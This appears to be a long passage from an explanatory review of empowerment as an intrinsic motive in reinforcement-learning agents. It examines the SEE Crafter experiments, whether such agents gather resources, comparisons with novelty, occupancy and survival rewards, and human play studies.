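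While λ is 0, the reward therefore keeps growing as a skill carries the agent further, even when the classifier can already identify the skill with near certainty. This encourages the agent to explore, but the skill values are no longer a lower bound on empowerment and can greatly exceed it. The same applies, to a lesser degree, until λ reaches 1. The seeking policy's reward comes from these values throughout training, so its early behaviour is weak evidence about empowerment maximisation. Keeping λ at 0 or at 1 throughout made little difference in the continuous tests but mattered more in Crafter.

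The formula also caps SEE's normalised score at log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, because the true skill is one of the 1,024 in the average. An agent with 15 bits of control would receive no more reward than one with 10. In a study of accumulation, an agent that stopped gathering at this ceiling could appear to have had enough, when the estimator could no longer register any gain.

### High scores for tiny movements

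In a continuous world, a classifier can tell skills apart by differences that hardly matter. A robot could earn a high score by standing still and setting one joint to slightly different angles. Ji and colleagues found that a sufficiently flexible classifier could produce arbitrarily large empowerment estimates for skills that barely changed the state.

The main remedy is to add random noise to the states that the classifier sees during training. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the tests with the four-legged robot and 0.01 in the test with blocks. With noise of 0.05, an observer comparing two outcomes that differ by 0.01 in one feature would tell them apart correctly only about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Outcomes that differ by 1 would still be easy to tell apart. The agent therefore has to make changes larger than the noise to earn a high score. The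 policies train without this noise, so they can still use precise observations for control.

The designer chooses the noise level, just as they choose the outcome variables. The noise level determines the smallest change that counts, and a change in a joint angle may matter more or less than an equal change in position. Ji and colleagues used no noise in the crafting game, which has a discrete inventory.

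The classifier's simple form also helps. Ji and colleagues replaced the difference φ(s₊) − φ(s₀) with a more general network that took both states together. With this network, the ball in the soccer test visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 under the original design, and the learned skills barely moved it. When all features of the robot and ball counted as outcomes, the general network gave higher empowerment estimates, but the seeking policy ended further from the centre of the arena. Estimates from different versions are not strictly comparable, but this result shows why a rising empowerment curve is poor evidence by itself. Ji and colleagues therefore also measured what the agents did, such as how close they came to the ball.

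### An ant, a ball and three blocks

The continuous tests used two simulated settings. One is an arena with a ball and a four-legged robot called an ant. In the Ant test, the outcomes were all 42 features of the robot and ball, including joint angles and positions. In the AntSoccer test, the only outcome was the ball's position. The other setting, BuilderBench, has a robotic gripper and three cubes in the corner of a walled play area. The outcomes there were the cubes' positions.

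Ji and colleagues compared SEE with LatentGCE and with the 2015 method of Mohamed and Rezende, which they call VIM. They counted the same outcomes for all three methods in each test. Training lasted 500 million steps in Ant and AntSoccer and 100 million in BuilderBench. They trained SEE and LatentGCE five times each, from different random seeds, and VIM three times. They evaluated the agents in 128 newly generated episodes.

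| Test | Seeking policy under SEE | LatentGCE | VIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Walked to the central area and stayed | Barely moved | Barely moved |
| AntSoccer | Approached the ball | Did not reach the ball consistently; sometimes kicked it into a corner | Mostly stayed where it was |
| BuilderBench | Moved behind the cubes and stayed | Disturbed the cubes but did not stay close | Disturbed the cubes but did not stay close |

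After the switch, SEE's skills spread across the arena in Ant, kicked the ball in different directions in AntSoccer and knocked the cubes around in BuilderBench. LatentGCE sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, which reduces empowerment because the walls then limit where the ball can go next.

The comparison with the older methods is less reliable than the results for SEE. Ji and colleagues had to reimplement both baselines, because VIM has no public implementation and LatentGCE's lacks the part that learns the codes. They replaced LatentGCE's image networks with ones suited to numerical observations. They also shortened VIM's horizon from 100 steps to 30, because it was unstable, and set its negative empowerment estimates to zero when using them as rewards.

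They checked the new versions on a pendulum and on a ball in a box, with one training run for each map. Their LatentGCE found the most empowered states in both. Their reimplementation of VIM found neither the upright pendulum nor the centre of the box. Zhao and colleagues' version had found the centre, so the reimplementation may understate what the 2015 method can do. The comparison also leaves out Karl and colleagues' method, which Zhao and colleagues had found more stable than VIM. SEE worked in these tests, but a well-tuned version of an older method might have worked too.

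The results are also weak evidence about acquisition. An ant that walks to the middle of an arena has not acquired anything. In AntSoccer and BuilderBench, the agents approached the only objects whose positions counted, as an agent following the map from the 2005 box experiment would have done. AntSoccer is an especially easy case, because the ball starts at the centre of the arena and the ant starts most of the way there. SEE's agents did have to learn to control a body with many joints and discover what they could do with the objects, whereas the agents in the block world had an exact model. But none of these tests gave the agent an inventory or any reason to accumulate objects.

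## What does the 2026 Crafter experiment show?

In Crafter, SEE's agents had an inventory, a chain of recipes and enemies, which the continuous tests lacked. Ji and colleagues found that agents collected wood and saplings, built crafting tables, made tools and fought zombies without a reward from the game. This is the best evidence so far that empowerment leads agents to gather resources in a large world, but it is weaker evidence of a general drive for resources, mainly because the empowerment reward measured the agents' control over their own inventory.

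### How the run worked

The agents played Craftax-Classic, the fast version of Crafter. At each step, an agent received 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings, its inventory and its physical condition. It chose one of 17 actions, such as moving left, sleeping, placing a stone or making a wooden pickaxe. The seeking policy, which SEE trains to reach states with high empowerment, played the first 100 steps of each episode. A randomly chosen skill played the rest, up to 900 more steps. Because the agent sees only a small part of the map, both policies had a memory, which the program wiped when the skill took over.

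The policies could use all 1,345 numbers, but the classifier that scored the skills received only 12, which described the inventory. That number matches the game's six materials (saplings, wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds) and six tools (a pickaxe and a sword in each of wood, stone and iron). A skill therefore scored well if the classifier could identify it from changes in the inventory.

In the continuous tests, the classifier also learned from states in the middle of a skill's run. For Crafter, Ji and colleagues used a variant that stays closer to the definition of empowerment. The program copied the state in which a skill was about to start, ran a new random skill from the copy, and trained the classifier only on these side runs. Because the program picked each skill without regard to the state, the classifier could not infer the skill from the starting state alone. This method only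 works where a program can copy the whole world, as in a game.

### Seven or eight achievements

Ji and colleagues trained SEE agents from five random seeds and tested each one in 128 new worlds. The agents consistently unlocked 7 to 8 of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode, which are milestones such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. The best earlier method that did not use the game's rewards, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), reached about 5.5. It rewarded agents for visiting states with unpredictable futures.

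Hafner's measured success rates in the original game add up to about 2.3 achievements per episode for random actions and about 14 for human experts. Matthews and colleagues trained an agent on the game's own rewards for a billion steps, and it reliably unlocked 20 achievements. These comparisons are rough, partly because SEE's test stopped at 1,000 steps, while a normal episode can last 10,000.

The paper's text links the 7 to 8 achievements to 1 billion training steps, the same number Mohamed and colleagues used, but its table of settings lists 2 billion for each seed. The reward schedule fits the longer run. The normalising term, which turns the skills' reward into a lower bound on empowerment, starts to phase in at 600 million steps and reaches full strength at 1.6 billion, which are 30 and 80 per cent of 2 billion. The simplest explanation for the mismatch is that the agents had already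 reached 7 to 8 achievements halfway through a run of 2 billion steps. The term's weight was only 0.4 at that point, so the reward was not yet a true lower bound.

Neither figure includes the side runs, which add 0.9 steps for every step of play. Counting these, the program had simulated 1.9 billion steps by halfway and 3.8 billion by the end, and SEE had almost twice as much experience as the method it beat. However, the side runs trained only the classifier, and neither policy learned from them directly.

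The choice of outcome variables may have mattered more. Twelve of the 22 achievements are for first obtaining one of the six materials or six tools, and SEE rewarded control over exactly those items. Mohamed and colleagues describe no such restriction for their agents in this game. Some of SEE's lead could therefore come from its focus on the inventory, which would have helped other methods too. The achievement count and the empowerment estimate also largely concern the same part of the game, although the program calculates them separately and Ji and colleagues present the count as an independent measure.

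Ji and colleagues have released their code, but no independent replication or published criticism of the Crafter result was known as of early December 2026.

### What the agents did

Ji and colleagues show one episode in detail. In the first 100 steps, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Ji and colleagues then ran several skills from the resulting state. Between them, the skills made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, mined stone, built a furnace, defeated an enemy, and slept and woke up.

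The seeking policy learned to gather many different materials, and its estimated empowerment rose over the episode. This fits the theory's prediction that a few units of each material give an agent more control than a large amount of one.

Chance explains some of these achievements but not others. In Hafner's tests, a player choosing actions at random collected a sapling in 50 per cent of episodes, planted one in 45 per cent and woke from sleep in 94 per cent, so these achievements are weak evidence that a trained agent has learned anything. But the random player made a wooden sword in only 0.3 per cent of episodes and almost never mined stone, so SEE's agents had learned to use materials, without a reward for any particular recipe.

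The agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Health was not among the 12 outcome variables, so they had no direct reward for staying healthy, but they had a reason to avoid death because a dead agent cannot change its inventory. This supports the prediction that empowerment leads to survival, although almost any reward that an agent can keep earning while alive would also give it a reason to avoid death.

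For comparison, Ji and colleagues report that an agent given one point for every step it survived learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. They mention this in a single sentence, without achievement counts. If the result holds up, crafting was not just a by-product of staying alive. But the comparison does not show that empowerment was necessary, because the survival agent was not rewarded for changing its inventory. A simpler reward for doing so, such as a point for every new item, might also have led to crafting.

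### Were possessions the goal?

Ji and colleagues left health, hunger and thirst out of the variables that agents were rewarded for controlling, so that agents would not learn to make themselves ill or hungry. The remaining variables were all possessions, so an agent that collected some was doing roughly what its designers had asked.

The agent's behavior depends on the choice of outcome variables, as it did in the 2005 box experiment. An agent in Crafter might ignore wood if wood did not affect those variables.

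One point in the experiment's favour is that controlling an inventory is different from having a large one. Suppose an agent has a pickaxe, can carry at most nine stones and looks five steps ahead. Beside a rock face, it can mine a stone, put one down or wait at each step. On open grass, it can only put stones down or wait. The table shows how many different amounts of stone it could end up with.

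| Stones held now | Beside a rock face | On open grass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 outcomes (2.58 bits) | 1 outcome (0 bits) |
| 5 | 10 outcomes (3.32 bits) | 6 outcomes (2.58 bits) |
| 9 | 6 outcomes (2.58 bits) | 6 outcomes (2.58 bits) |

Beside the rock face, the agent has the most control when its load is half full, because the number of stones can then go either up or down. On grass, five stones give it as much control as nine. A reward of one point per stone would favour nine stones everywhere. An agent that maximises control over its inventory therefore has a reason to gather, but it has no reason to continue well before it reaches the most it can carry.

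The reward also didn't include any recipes. The agents discovered that they could use wood to make a table, a table to make tools, and a pickaxe to collect stone, even though they could have gained some control by picking up and replanting saplings for the whole episode. Each step gave them access to inventories they couldn't reach before, which is how tools should become valuable according to the theory.

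The agents had two reasons to collect wood. They could use it to make tools, and the amount of wood was itself one of the 12 outcome variables. The experiment cannot separate these reasons, and only the first would carry over to an agent whose reward concerns something else. The 2014 block world of Salge and colleagues remains better evidence on this point, because only places counted toward its agent's reward. Crafter extends the finding to a large world with recipes, but the reason for the gathering is less clear.

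### Too little room for a surplus

The achievement count doesn't measure how much the agents gathered. Crafter records an achievement only the first time it happens in an episode, so an agent that collects one log scores the same as an agent that collects many. Ji and colleagues measured the number of achievements. They also describe agents accumulating many resources, but they support this with pictures of selected episodes.

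The game also limits how much an agent can carry. In full Craftax, the larger game that Matthews and colleagues built on Crafter, a player can hold up to 99 of each item. They gave it a sharper image than Craftax-Classic because it has to display numbers above 9, which implies that a Craftax-Classic player can carry at most nine of each item.

For most items, nine is too few to be a surplus. The program trained the classifier on outcomes sampled with a discount factor of 0.95, which puts them 20 steps ahead on average. In 20 steps, an agent with enough space could put down all nine stones, so even a full load would be useful to it. Diamonds are an exception, since no action in Hafner's list uses one, but they are among the hardest things in the game to obtain.

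SEE also caps the normalised score at 10 bits. An agent that could set its stock of each of three materials to any number from zero to nine could produce 1,000 different inventories, or 9.97 bits. Controlling a fourth material would add almost nothing to its reward, so the cap alone might lead it to stop gathering.

The seeking policy also ran for only 100 steps, always from the start of a new world, before handing over. Those steps show how an agent with nothing gets started, but not whether the same policy would keep gathering after a thousand steps, when its inventory was full and the nearest trees were gone.

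The short horizon also reduces the value of long recipes. With a discount factor of 0.95, the chance that an outcome lies more than 60 steps ahead is about 5 per cent. The seeking policy discounted its future empowerment by the same factor, so on average its reward depended on events about 40 steps away. An agent with nothing would rarely get an iron pickaxe in that time.

The short horizon arguably makes the gathering more impressive. An agent that looks only 20 steps ahead has little reason to stock up, yet these agents did, so agents with longer horizons should gather more. The theory supports this inference, because under the theory agents with longer horizons gather more before they stop. It is still an inference, though, and Craftax-Classic is a poor place to check it because its limit on how much an agent can carry would hide the difference.

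### Which policy gathered, and which one built?

Ji and colleagues write that the seeking policy "accrues" power and the skills "spend" it. The headline figure of 7 to 8 achievements combines the results of both policies, but only the seeking policy's behaviour shows what an empowerment-driven agent seeks.

In the episode described above, the seeking policy collected the wood, placed the table and made the sword. The pickaxe, the stone, the furnace and the fight came from skills, which had nine times as many steps available as the seeking policy. The mining and the furnace are therefore not evidence that empowered agents seek resources.

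The seeking policy's behavior in that episode still supports the prediction. It collected wood, which has several possible uses. Building the table used up some of the wood but allowed the agent to make a pickaxe or a sword, so later skills could produce a wider range of inventories. The program wiped the agent's memory before each skill, so the benefit had to come from the agent's position, surroundings or possessions, rather than from anything the seeking policy remembered about the map. The results did not change much when Ji and colleagues kept the memory.

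The sword is harder to explain because making it gave up an option. The agent could have ended up with or without a sword, but once it made one, it had the sword permanently and less wood. A sword may help the agent survive, which would preserve its control over everything else. Alternatively, the seeking policy may have kept a behaviour from early training, when the reward favoured large changes to the inventory. A single episode cannot show which explanation is right, but an agent that makes a tool is not always seeking control.

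### Houses made of saplings and tables

Early in training, the agents built "houses" by surrounding themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when more zombies appear. Ji and colleagues interpret this as defence, and as a more complex version of the building that Salge and colleagues saw in their block world.

The evidence for the houses consists of still images from selected episodes. The main example comes from one seed, and an appendix shows one episode from each of the other four. All five runs therefore produced some building, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of a single run. The images do not show how often the agents built or how often a house kept the zombies out.

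The timing makes the houses harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues do not say exactly when "early in training" the agent built them. If it was within the first 600 million steps, before the normalising term began to phase in, the agent built them when its reward had least to do with empowerment as defined. The unnormalised reward might still explain the houses, but only as a way of surviving, because it depends on distinguishable skills and an agent must stay alive to run them.

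The houses might also be a side effect of managing the inventory. An agent needs a sapling to place a plant and wood to place a table. A skill distinguished by a falling number of saplings has to plant them somewhere, and a row of plants and tables would be left behind. The tiles themselves were not among the outcome variables. However, the agents built at night, when enemies were around, which counts against this explanation. Comparing how many tiles the agents placed by day and by night, and with and without zombies nearby, would help decide between the two explanations.

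Agents can learn to build shelters in Crafter without empowerment. Hafner trained an agent called DreamerV2 on Crafter's ordinary rewards for 50 million steps, and it learned to dig caves and block the entrances with stones to keep out zombies. It also sometimes planted many saplings and defended them until it could eat the fruit. Shelter in Crafter is useful to almost any agent that benefits from staying alive. If the empowered agents' houses were shelters, they show that these agents could discover this too.

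### When achievements and empowerment disagree

Ji and colleagues also trained altered versions of SEE, with three seeds for each. These tests provide the most direct evidence on whether empowerment caused the crafting.

| Version | Achievements | Empowerment estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SEE, with the normalising term phased in | 7 to 8 | Rose steadily, and ended higher than with the term on from the start |
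| Term off throughout | More than 9 | No longer a lower bound on empowerment |
| Term on throughout | Far fewer | Much lower |
| Classifier also trained on states from the middle of a run | High | Collapsed |

The agents with the term off had the most achievements, even though their reward matched empowerment least closely. Without the term, a skill gets more reward the further it moves the inventory from its starting state, measured in the classifier's learned coordinates. This encourages the agent to make large changes to what it owns, which is a good way to collect achievements. The gathering in the published version may have begun for the same reason, since its first 600 million steps used the same reward.

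Gathering could still be a habit left over from the early stage, even though the published version trained with the term at full strength for its last 400 million steps. That would have been enough time for the agents to stop gathering if it did nothing for empowerment, had the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the policies, stayed constant. But it fell steadily to zero over the run and was already down to a fifth of its original value when the term reached full strength, so the policies may have been changing too little for the agents to lose the habit.

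With the term on from the start, the faithful reward produced the least crafting. This is weak evidence against empowerment, because the agents in that version also had much lower empowerment estimates and so failed at their own objective. They probably explored too little to find out what the materials were for. Between this version and the published one, more crafting went together with more estimated empowerment, as the theory predicts. The comparison does show that, at least with this algorithm, the faithful reward could not get the agents to craft much without a period of exploration under a different reward.

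In the last version in the table, agents scored well on achievements while their estimated empowerment collapsed. The seeking policy's reward consists of these estimates, so the collapse left it with little to pursue, and the achievements probably came from the skills. Alternatively, the estimator may have missed control that the agents had. In either case, a high achievement count does not show that an agent was seeking empowerment, and researchers who use the count as a proxy could mistake good exploration for a drive towards control.

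The best support for the empowerment explanation comes from another alteration. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes, as in the continuous tests, and gave the seeking policy a quarter of them, it did not accumulate many achievements. Its gathering depended on the agent practising skills with the wood and saplings it had just collected, which a general tendency to explore or a preference for items should not have required. This is as expected if the policy valued materials for what its skills could do with them, and it fits the earlier argument that an agent has little reason to gather a material before it has learned a use for it.

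## Do agents with other built-in motives gather resources too?

An agent that collects wood may be seeking control, novelty, variety or survival. If nine in ten empowerment-driven agents and nine in ten novelty seekers gathered wood in some world, seeing an agent gather wood would not help an observer tell which of the two motives it had. Gathering is evidence of a drive for control only if agents with other motives gather less or gather differently.

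### Several reasons to pick up wood

A novelty reward is high when the agent observes something unfamiliar. Gathering resources can earn this reward, since a first log changes the inventory and a pickaxe lets the agent dig into rock it has never seen. However, Mohamed and colleagues note that two common versions, random network distillation (RND) and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), tend towards zero as the agent covers the states it can reach. A novelty-seeking agent therefore has less reason to collect wood late in training, although an unusual combination of items could still be new to it.

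Other built-in motives also lead agents to gather wood, but for different reasons. An agent that prefers unpredictable futures benefits from wood because several different things could happen next. One that prefers to vary its actions benefits because wood lets it use more recipes. An agent that only wants to survive can use wood for a sword or a barrier, but it has no use for a furnace unless the furnace helps it live longer.

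### Unpredictable futures in Crafter

The exploration method of Mohamed and colleagues, C-TeC, trains two neural networks. One turns the current state and action into a vector φ, and the other turns a later state into a vector ψ. Training brings the two vectors together when the later state really followed, and pushes them apart when it came from elsewhere in the agent's experience. The reward is the distance that remains:

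r = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s₊)‖

It is high when the networks cannot tell from the present what will come later. If they were perfect, the average reward for an action would be

H(S₊ | s, a) + E[log p(s₊)]

where p(s₊) is how often the later state appears in the agent's past experience. The first term measures how uncertain the future is. The second is higher when the possible futures are familiar, so the agent does not simply chase whatever it has never seen.

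Suppose four outcomes have been equally common in the past. An action that leaves all four equally likely scores 2 − 2 = 0 bits, the highest possible score. An action that determines the outcome scores 0 − 2 = −2 bits. Picking up wood can score well because it leaves several outcomes open, but committing to one of them scores badly. The score is the same whether the agent's later choices or the roll of a die will decide between the four.

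Averaged over the agent's experience, C-TeC's ideal reward is the negative of the mutual information between the present (the state and action together) and the future. Part of that information measures how much the action influences what follows, which an empowerment maximiser tries to increase. C-TeC's reward therefore falls as the agent's current action determines more of its future, though the two rewards are not exact opposites, because empowerment compares actions from one fixed state.

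Without any reward from the game, agents trained this way nevertheless unlocked more achievements in Crafter than agents trained with RND, ICM or a third exploration bonus called E3B. Ji and colleagues put the average at about 5.5 of the 22 achievements, compared with 7 to 8 for SEE. Only five achievements are possible without collecting a material: drinking, eating a cow, waking up, and defeating a zombie or a skeleton. An average of 5.5 therefore means the agents collected something in at least some episodes, though it may often have been a sapling, which is easy to find by chance.

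In one respect, this is better evidence than SEE's that a rich world encourages gathering, because the reward apparently covered more than the inventory and so gave the agents no special reason to care about possessions. The reward also had a shorter horizon than SEE's. Each further step multiplied a later state's weight by 0.3, so a state three steps further on counted for less than 3 per cent as much. As with SEE, though, the number of achievements does not show how much the agents hoarded.

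The reward used in practice also differs from the ideal one, because an agent can earn it wherever its networks predict badly. Mohamed and colleagues found that exploration got worse when they replaced the two networks with a single, more general one. The mutual information formula therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour, and the Crafter result does not show that avoiding control causes agents to gather resources.

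Like empowered agents, C-TeC agents can choose to stay where many futures are possible. In a small tree-shaped world, the C-TeC agent preferred to wait at a branching point from which it could reach several states. An agent with a competing reward, ETD, which favours states that take a long time to reach from those already visited, went to the deepest point it could.

### Food as a means to keep moving

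Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act in order to keep doing varied things. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. An agent that follows it maximises

V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ))]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how varied their results are. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. In most of the experiments β was zero, so only the variety of actions counted.

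This formula doesn't reward food directly, but a starved agent's only action is to stay dead, so it earns nothing more. An agent that chooses among nine moves with equal probability earns log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would earn 317 bits if it lived forever and about 30 if it starved after ten steps. It would lose at most 16 bits by walking straight to food for five steps with no variation. The agent should therefore wander when it has plenty of energy and head directly for food when it is running out.

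Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid world of four rooms, each with a food source in one corner. Each step, whether the agent moved or waited, used one unit of energy, and the agent could store up to 100. The occupancy agent entered all four rooms and covered every location unless each meal provided very little energy. When its energy was low, it went to the food with almost no variation. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, and a random walker starved before exploring much of the grid.

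The occupancy agent built up a reserve and used it to travel, while the agent that valued food for itself mostly stayed at the source. An observer who measured only time spent near food would have been wrong about which agent had a use for a large reserve.

In another world, the agent was a mouse with one food source, a safe home and a cat that chased it. It often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It circled the obstacle clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, whereas an agent rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise about 90 per cent of the time. Both motives led to eating and escaping, but the agent rewarded only for survival had no reason to vary its route. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot, which went directly to a distant food source and then made random excursions away from it.

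These agents collected energy but not materials. Whether an occupancy agent would collect wood depends partly on which actions count as available. Crafter always offers the same 17 actions, but trying to place a table does nothing without wood. If the designer counts actions that have no effect, wood matters only when it helps the agent survive, but if the designer excludes them, having wood makes more actions available. This choice affects the agent's behavior much as the choice of outcome variables does for an empowerment agent.

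Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that occupancy agents avoid death only because their designers model it as a state with no entropy. He argues that in a physically realistic model, death breaks down the boundary between agent and environment and increases entropy, so it should attract these agents. The objection is strongest when β is positive and varied results count towards the reward. When β is zero, a dead agent earns nothing as long as it has no actions to choose from, but this still requires a model that separates the agent's actions from the rest of the world. An empowerment maximiser instead avoids death because it would no longer control its remains, however disordered they became.

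### Does an empowerment agent stay in one place?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also placed an empowerment agent in the four-room world. It preferred the middle of a room, from which it could reach many positions, and went to the food when its energy ran low, so it kept alternating between the two. The agent gathered energy but explored much less of the world than the occupancy agent.

This may reflect the agent's planning more than its motive. It looked only five steps ahead and always moved to the accessible state with the highest empowerment, whereas SEE's seeking policy adds up empowerment over a long future. Five units of energy are enough for any five-step walk, so a larger reserve would not have let the agent reach more positions within its horizon. The agent returned for food only when its energy was low, which the theory predicts when demand for a resource levels off early.

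Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, made the food supply uncertain. Their 5 × 5 grid had food sources in two opposite corners. In the main version, a full source had a 20 per cent chance of emptying at each step, and an empty one had the same chance of refilling. An agent could see whether a source held food only while standing on it, so elsewhere it had to estimate the probability. A meal provided 15 units of energy, and the agent could store up to 30.

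They compared an occupancy agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents try to reach preferred states and reduce their uncertainty. The active-inference agent preferred all states equally except starvation. A setting controlled how strictly it chose the action it rated best. At the setting where the two agents had similarly varied policies and comparable lifespans, they used the food very differently:

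| Measure | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The occupancy agent made more trips than the active-inference agent at any setting tested. With the strictest choice of actions, the active-inference agent spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one source and survived for 4,883 steps on average. With the loosest choice, it explored widely but survived for only 539 steps. Frequent visits to several resources can therefore come from a drive for variety, and an agent can survive for a long time by staying at one resource.

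The empowerment agent in this study reached one food source and explored only nearby. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute this to its five-step horizon, since the food sources are eight moves apart and the other two agents planned roughly 100 steps ahead. They did not try ten steps because the calculation would have taken much more computation. The agent's outcomes also included its energy level, so being near food gave it control over its energy as well as its position. The comparison cannot show that an empowerment agent that planned further ahead would stay at one source.

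### An earlier claim about tools

The idea that a drive to keep future options open could produce tool use long predates the Crafter experiments. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed a force that pushes a physical system towards states with a greater variety of possible future paths. In their simulations, a particle moved to the centre of a box and a pendulum swung upright. They also simulated versions of animal intelligence tests, and Physics Today's *simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* described the results as analogous to tool use and cooperation.

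Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the proposed force should be zero in such systems. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step. If the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the system starts, so every starting point has the same path entropy. Elastic walls do not change this. Kappen accepted that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation results, but not the particle or pendulum results, and noted that the original paper did not mention any need for them.

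The demonstrations are therefore weak evidence that a drive for varied futures leads to tool use. They are also not fully independent of empowerment research. Kiefer reports that a version of the force fits into the general family of empowerment measures described in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023).

### What would distinguish empowerment

Staying alive, eating, picking up materials and standing where many futures are possible each appear under more than one motive. Crafting seems to appear under fewer, since Ji and colleagues' agent, which was rewarded only for survival, did not learn the more complex recipes. But C-TeC's 5.5 achievements in Crafter suggest that agents can begin to use the game's materials without any reward for control.

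The difference between the motives is clearer for a stock that the agent never uses. Suppose an agent always has nine moves, and a single stone gives it a tenth action, which uses up the stone. An empowerment agent that counts whether it has spent the stone gains 1 bit at every step it keeps the stone, or 100 bits in total at a discount factor of 0.99. An occupancy agent benefits from the tenth action only if it sometimes takes it, so it should also gather stones, but it should spend them too. The first stone is worth about 2.6 bits over the occupancy agent's whole future, the second 1.8 and the third 1.4.

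Occupancy and empowerment agents also respond differently to events they can't control. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an occupancy agent a lever that opened a fence around a randomly moving pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time when only variety in its own actions counted, and almost constantly when variety in the results counted equally. An empowerment agent would value access to the lever because it could choose whether to confine the pet, but the pet's random wandering would add nothing to its control.

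The table sets out what each motive should lead an agent to do, if training succeeds.

| Motive | Keeps a stock it never uses? | Seeks random events it cannot influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Yes, until more adds no options | No |
| Novelty | Only while the stock is unfamiliar | Often, in simple versions |
| Unpredictable futures | No, because unused items do not vary its future | Sometimes, if chance changes where it ends up |
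| Varied action | Only as a reserve for later use | Only if varied results also count |
| Survival | Only as a reserve against danger or hunger | No |

Holding on to options without using them is therefore the best candidate for a behaviour that sets empowerment apart, especially if it continues once the items are familiar and when they do not help the agent survive. It would still not distinguish empowerment from other direct rewards for control, such as the measure of power proposed by Turner and colleagues. Some agents in the small worlds held on to options in this way, including the one that fetched a key and returned to the centre of its grid. The clearest sign in Crafter, an indirect one, is that gathering by SEE's seeking policy depended on practice with the skills. But no one has measured whether that policy would keep a varied stock intact when using it would close off options.

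## What do people and language-model agents add to the evidence?

People who play Crafter gather wood and make tools even when nobody rewards them for it, and researchers have measured how much empowerment they gain as they play. Other researchers have measured empowerment in language-model agents, which carry out tasks by browsing websites or using software tools. Nobody had trained these agents to maximise empowerment, and the people acted for their own reasons.

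This limits what the measurements can show, because control is often a by-product. Someone who buys a car to get to work can then reach many more places, so her empowerment has risen, but she may care only about the commute. Control is the reason for an agent's behaviour if researchers trained it to maximise empowerment, but high empowerment in an agent that pursues something else shows only that it has control, not that it sought control. Individual choices are better evidence of motives, especially if people prefer the option that opens up more possibilities when the alternatives are otherwise similar.

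### People in Crafter

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and several types of artificial agent in a slightly simplified version of Crafter. The people learned how the controller worked, then played for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective or visible score. On average, the children took over 1,300 actions and the adults over 2,700.

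Lidayan and colleagues trained 13 agents on each of three rewards, for 1 million steps per agent. NovelD rewards an agent for reaching the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations, and APT rewards it for experiencing a wide spread of situations (high entropy). The third reward was for unlocking achievements, as a check that the training worked. They did not train any agents on empowerment because of the computation required, a problem Ji and colleagues addressed with SEE.

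Adults did better than the NovelD and APT agents on all five of the study's exploration scores, which covered achievements and the share of the map visited. The NovelD agents did about as well as the children but visited less of the map.

To measure empowerment, Lidayan and colleagues looked one step ahead from each state a player had experienced and added up the results:

E_total = Σₛ max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

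A state consisted of what the player was facing, the inventory, and any gain in health, food, water or energy since the previous step. The researchers left out movements and estimated the effect of each action from the player's own history.

Because this is a sum, it can rise just because a player has seen more states. Suppose a player faces a tree and can either chop it or wait. When she has no logs, the two actions lead to different states, which adds 1 bit. Once she has one log, she is in a new state, and the same choice adds another bit. If she tries both actions each time until she has five logs, her total reaches 5 bits, although she never had more than 1 bit of control at a time.

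The total may be inflated further because Lidayan and colleagues assumed that untried actions could lead to any state with equal probability. A predictable result is easy to tell apart from a random one, so the formula, taken literally, can give a player almost 1 bit for trying a single action in a new state.

Achievement scores rose with empowerment and entropy in both adults and children, but with information gain (a measure of how much new experience the player gathers) only in adults. The link with empowerment is partly built into the measure, because collecting materials and making tools change the inventory, which creates new states that the measure adds up. People who played for longer could also score higher on both achievement and empowerment.

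All three versions of the study report a link between empowerment and human exploration, but the result for information gain changed. A 2023 workshop abstract, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, reported that human exploration correlated with all three measures. The preprint *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) found no such correlation for information gain. The study is therefore weak evidence that control explains human exploration better than curiosity does.

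The results for the artificial agents show that the total is weak evidence of an agent's motives. NovelD agents had higher empowerment than the children, although they were rewarded only for novelty. APT agents had the lowest entropy of the trained agents, although their reward was meant to increase it. Lidayan and colleagues measured variety among simplified states, and they suggest that APT was responding instead to variety in the agent's detailed observations.

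Empowerment might also rise because players pursue specific goals. A child who sets out to find meat or stone will gain control over more of the game without seeking control for its own sake. In recordings of the players, children who more often stated goals while talking to themselves, such as "I need meat!", tended to have higher achievement scores (a correlation of 0.80). The analysis included only ten children and cannot show whether stating goals helped them.

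### Choosing what to make next

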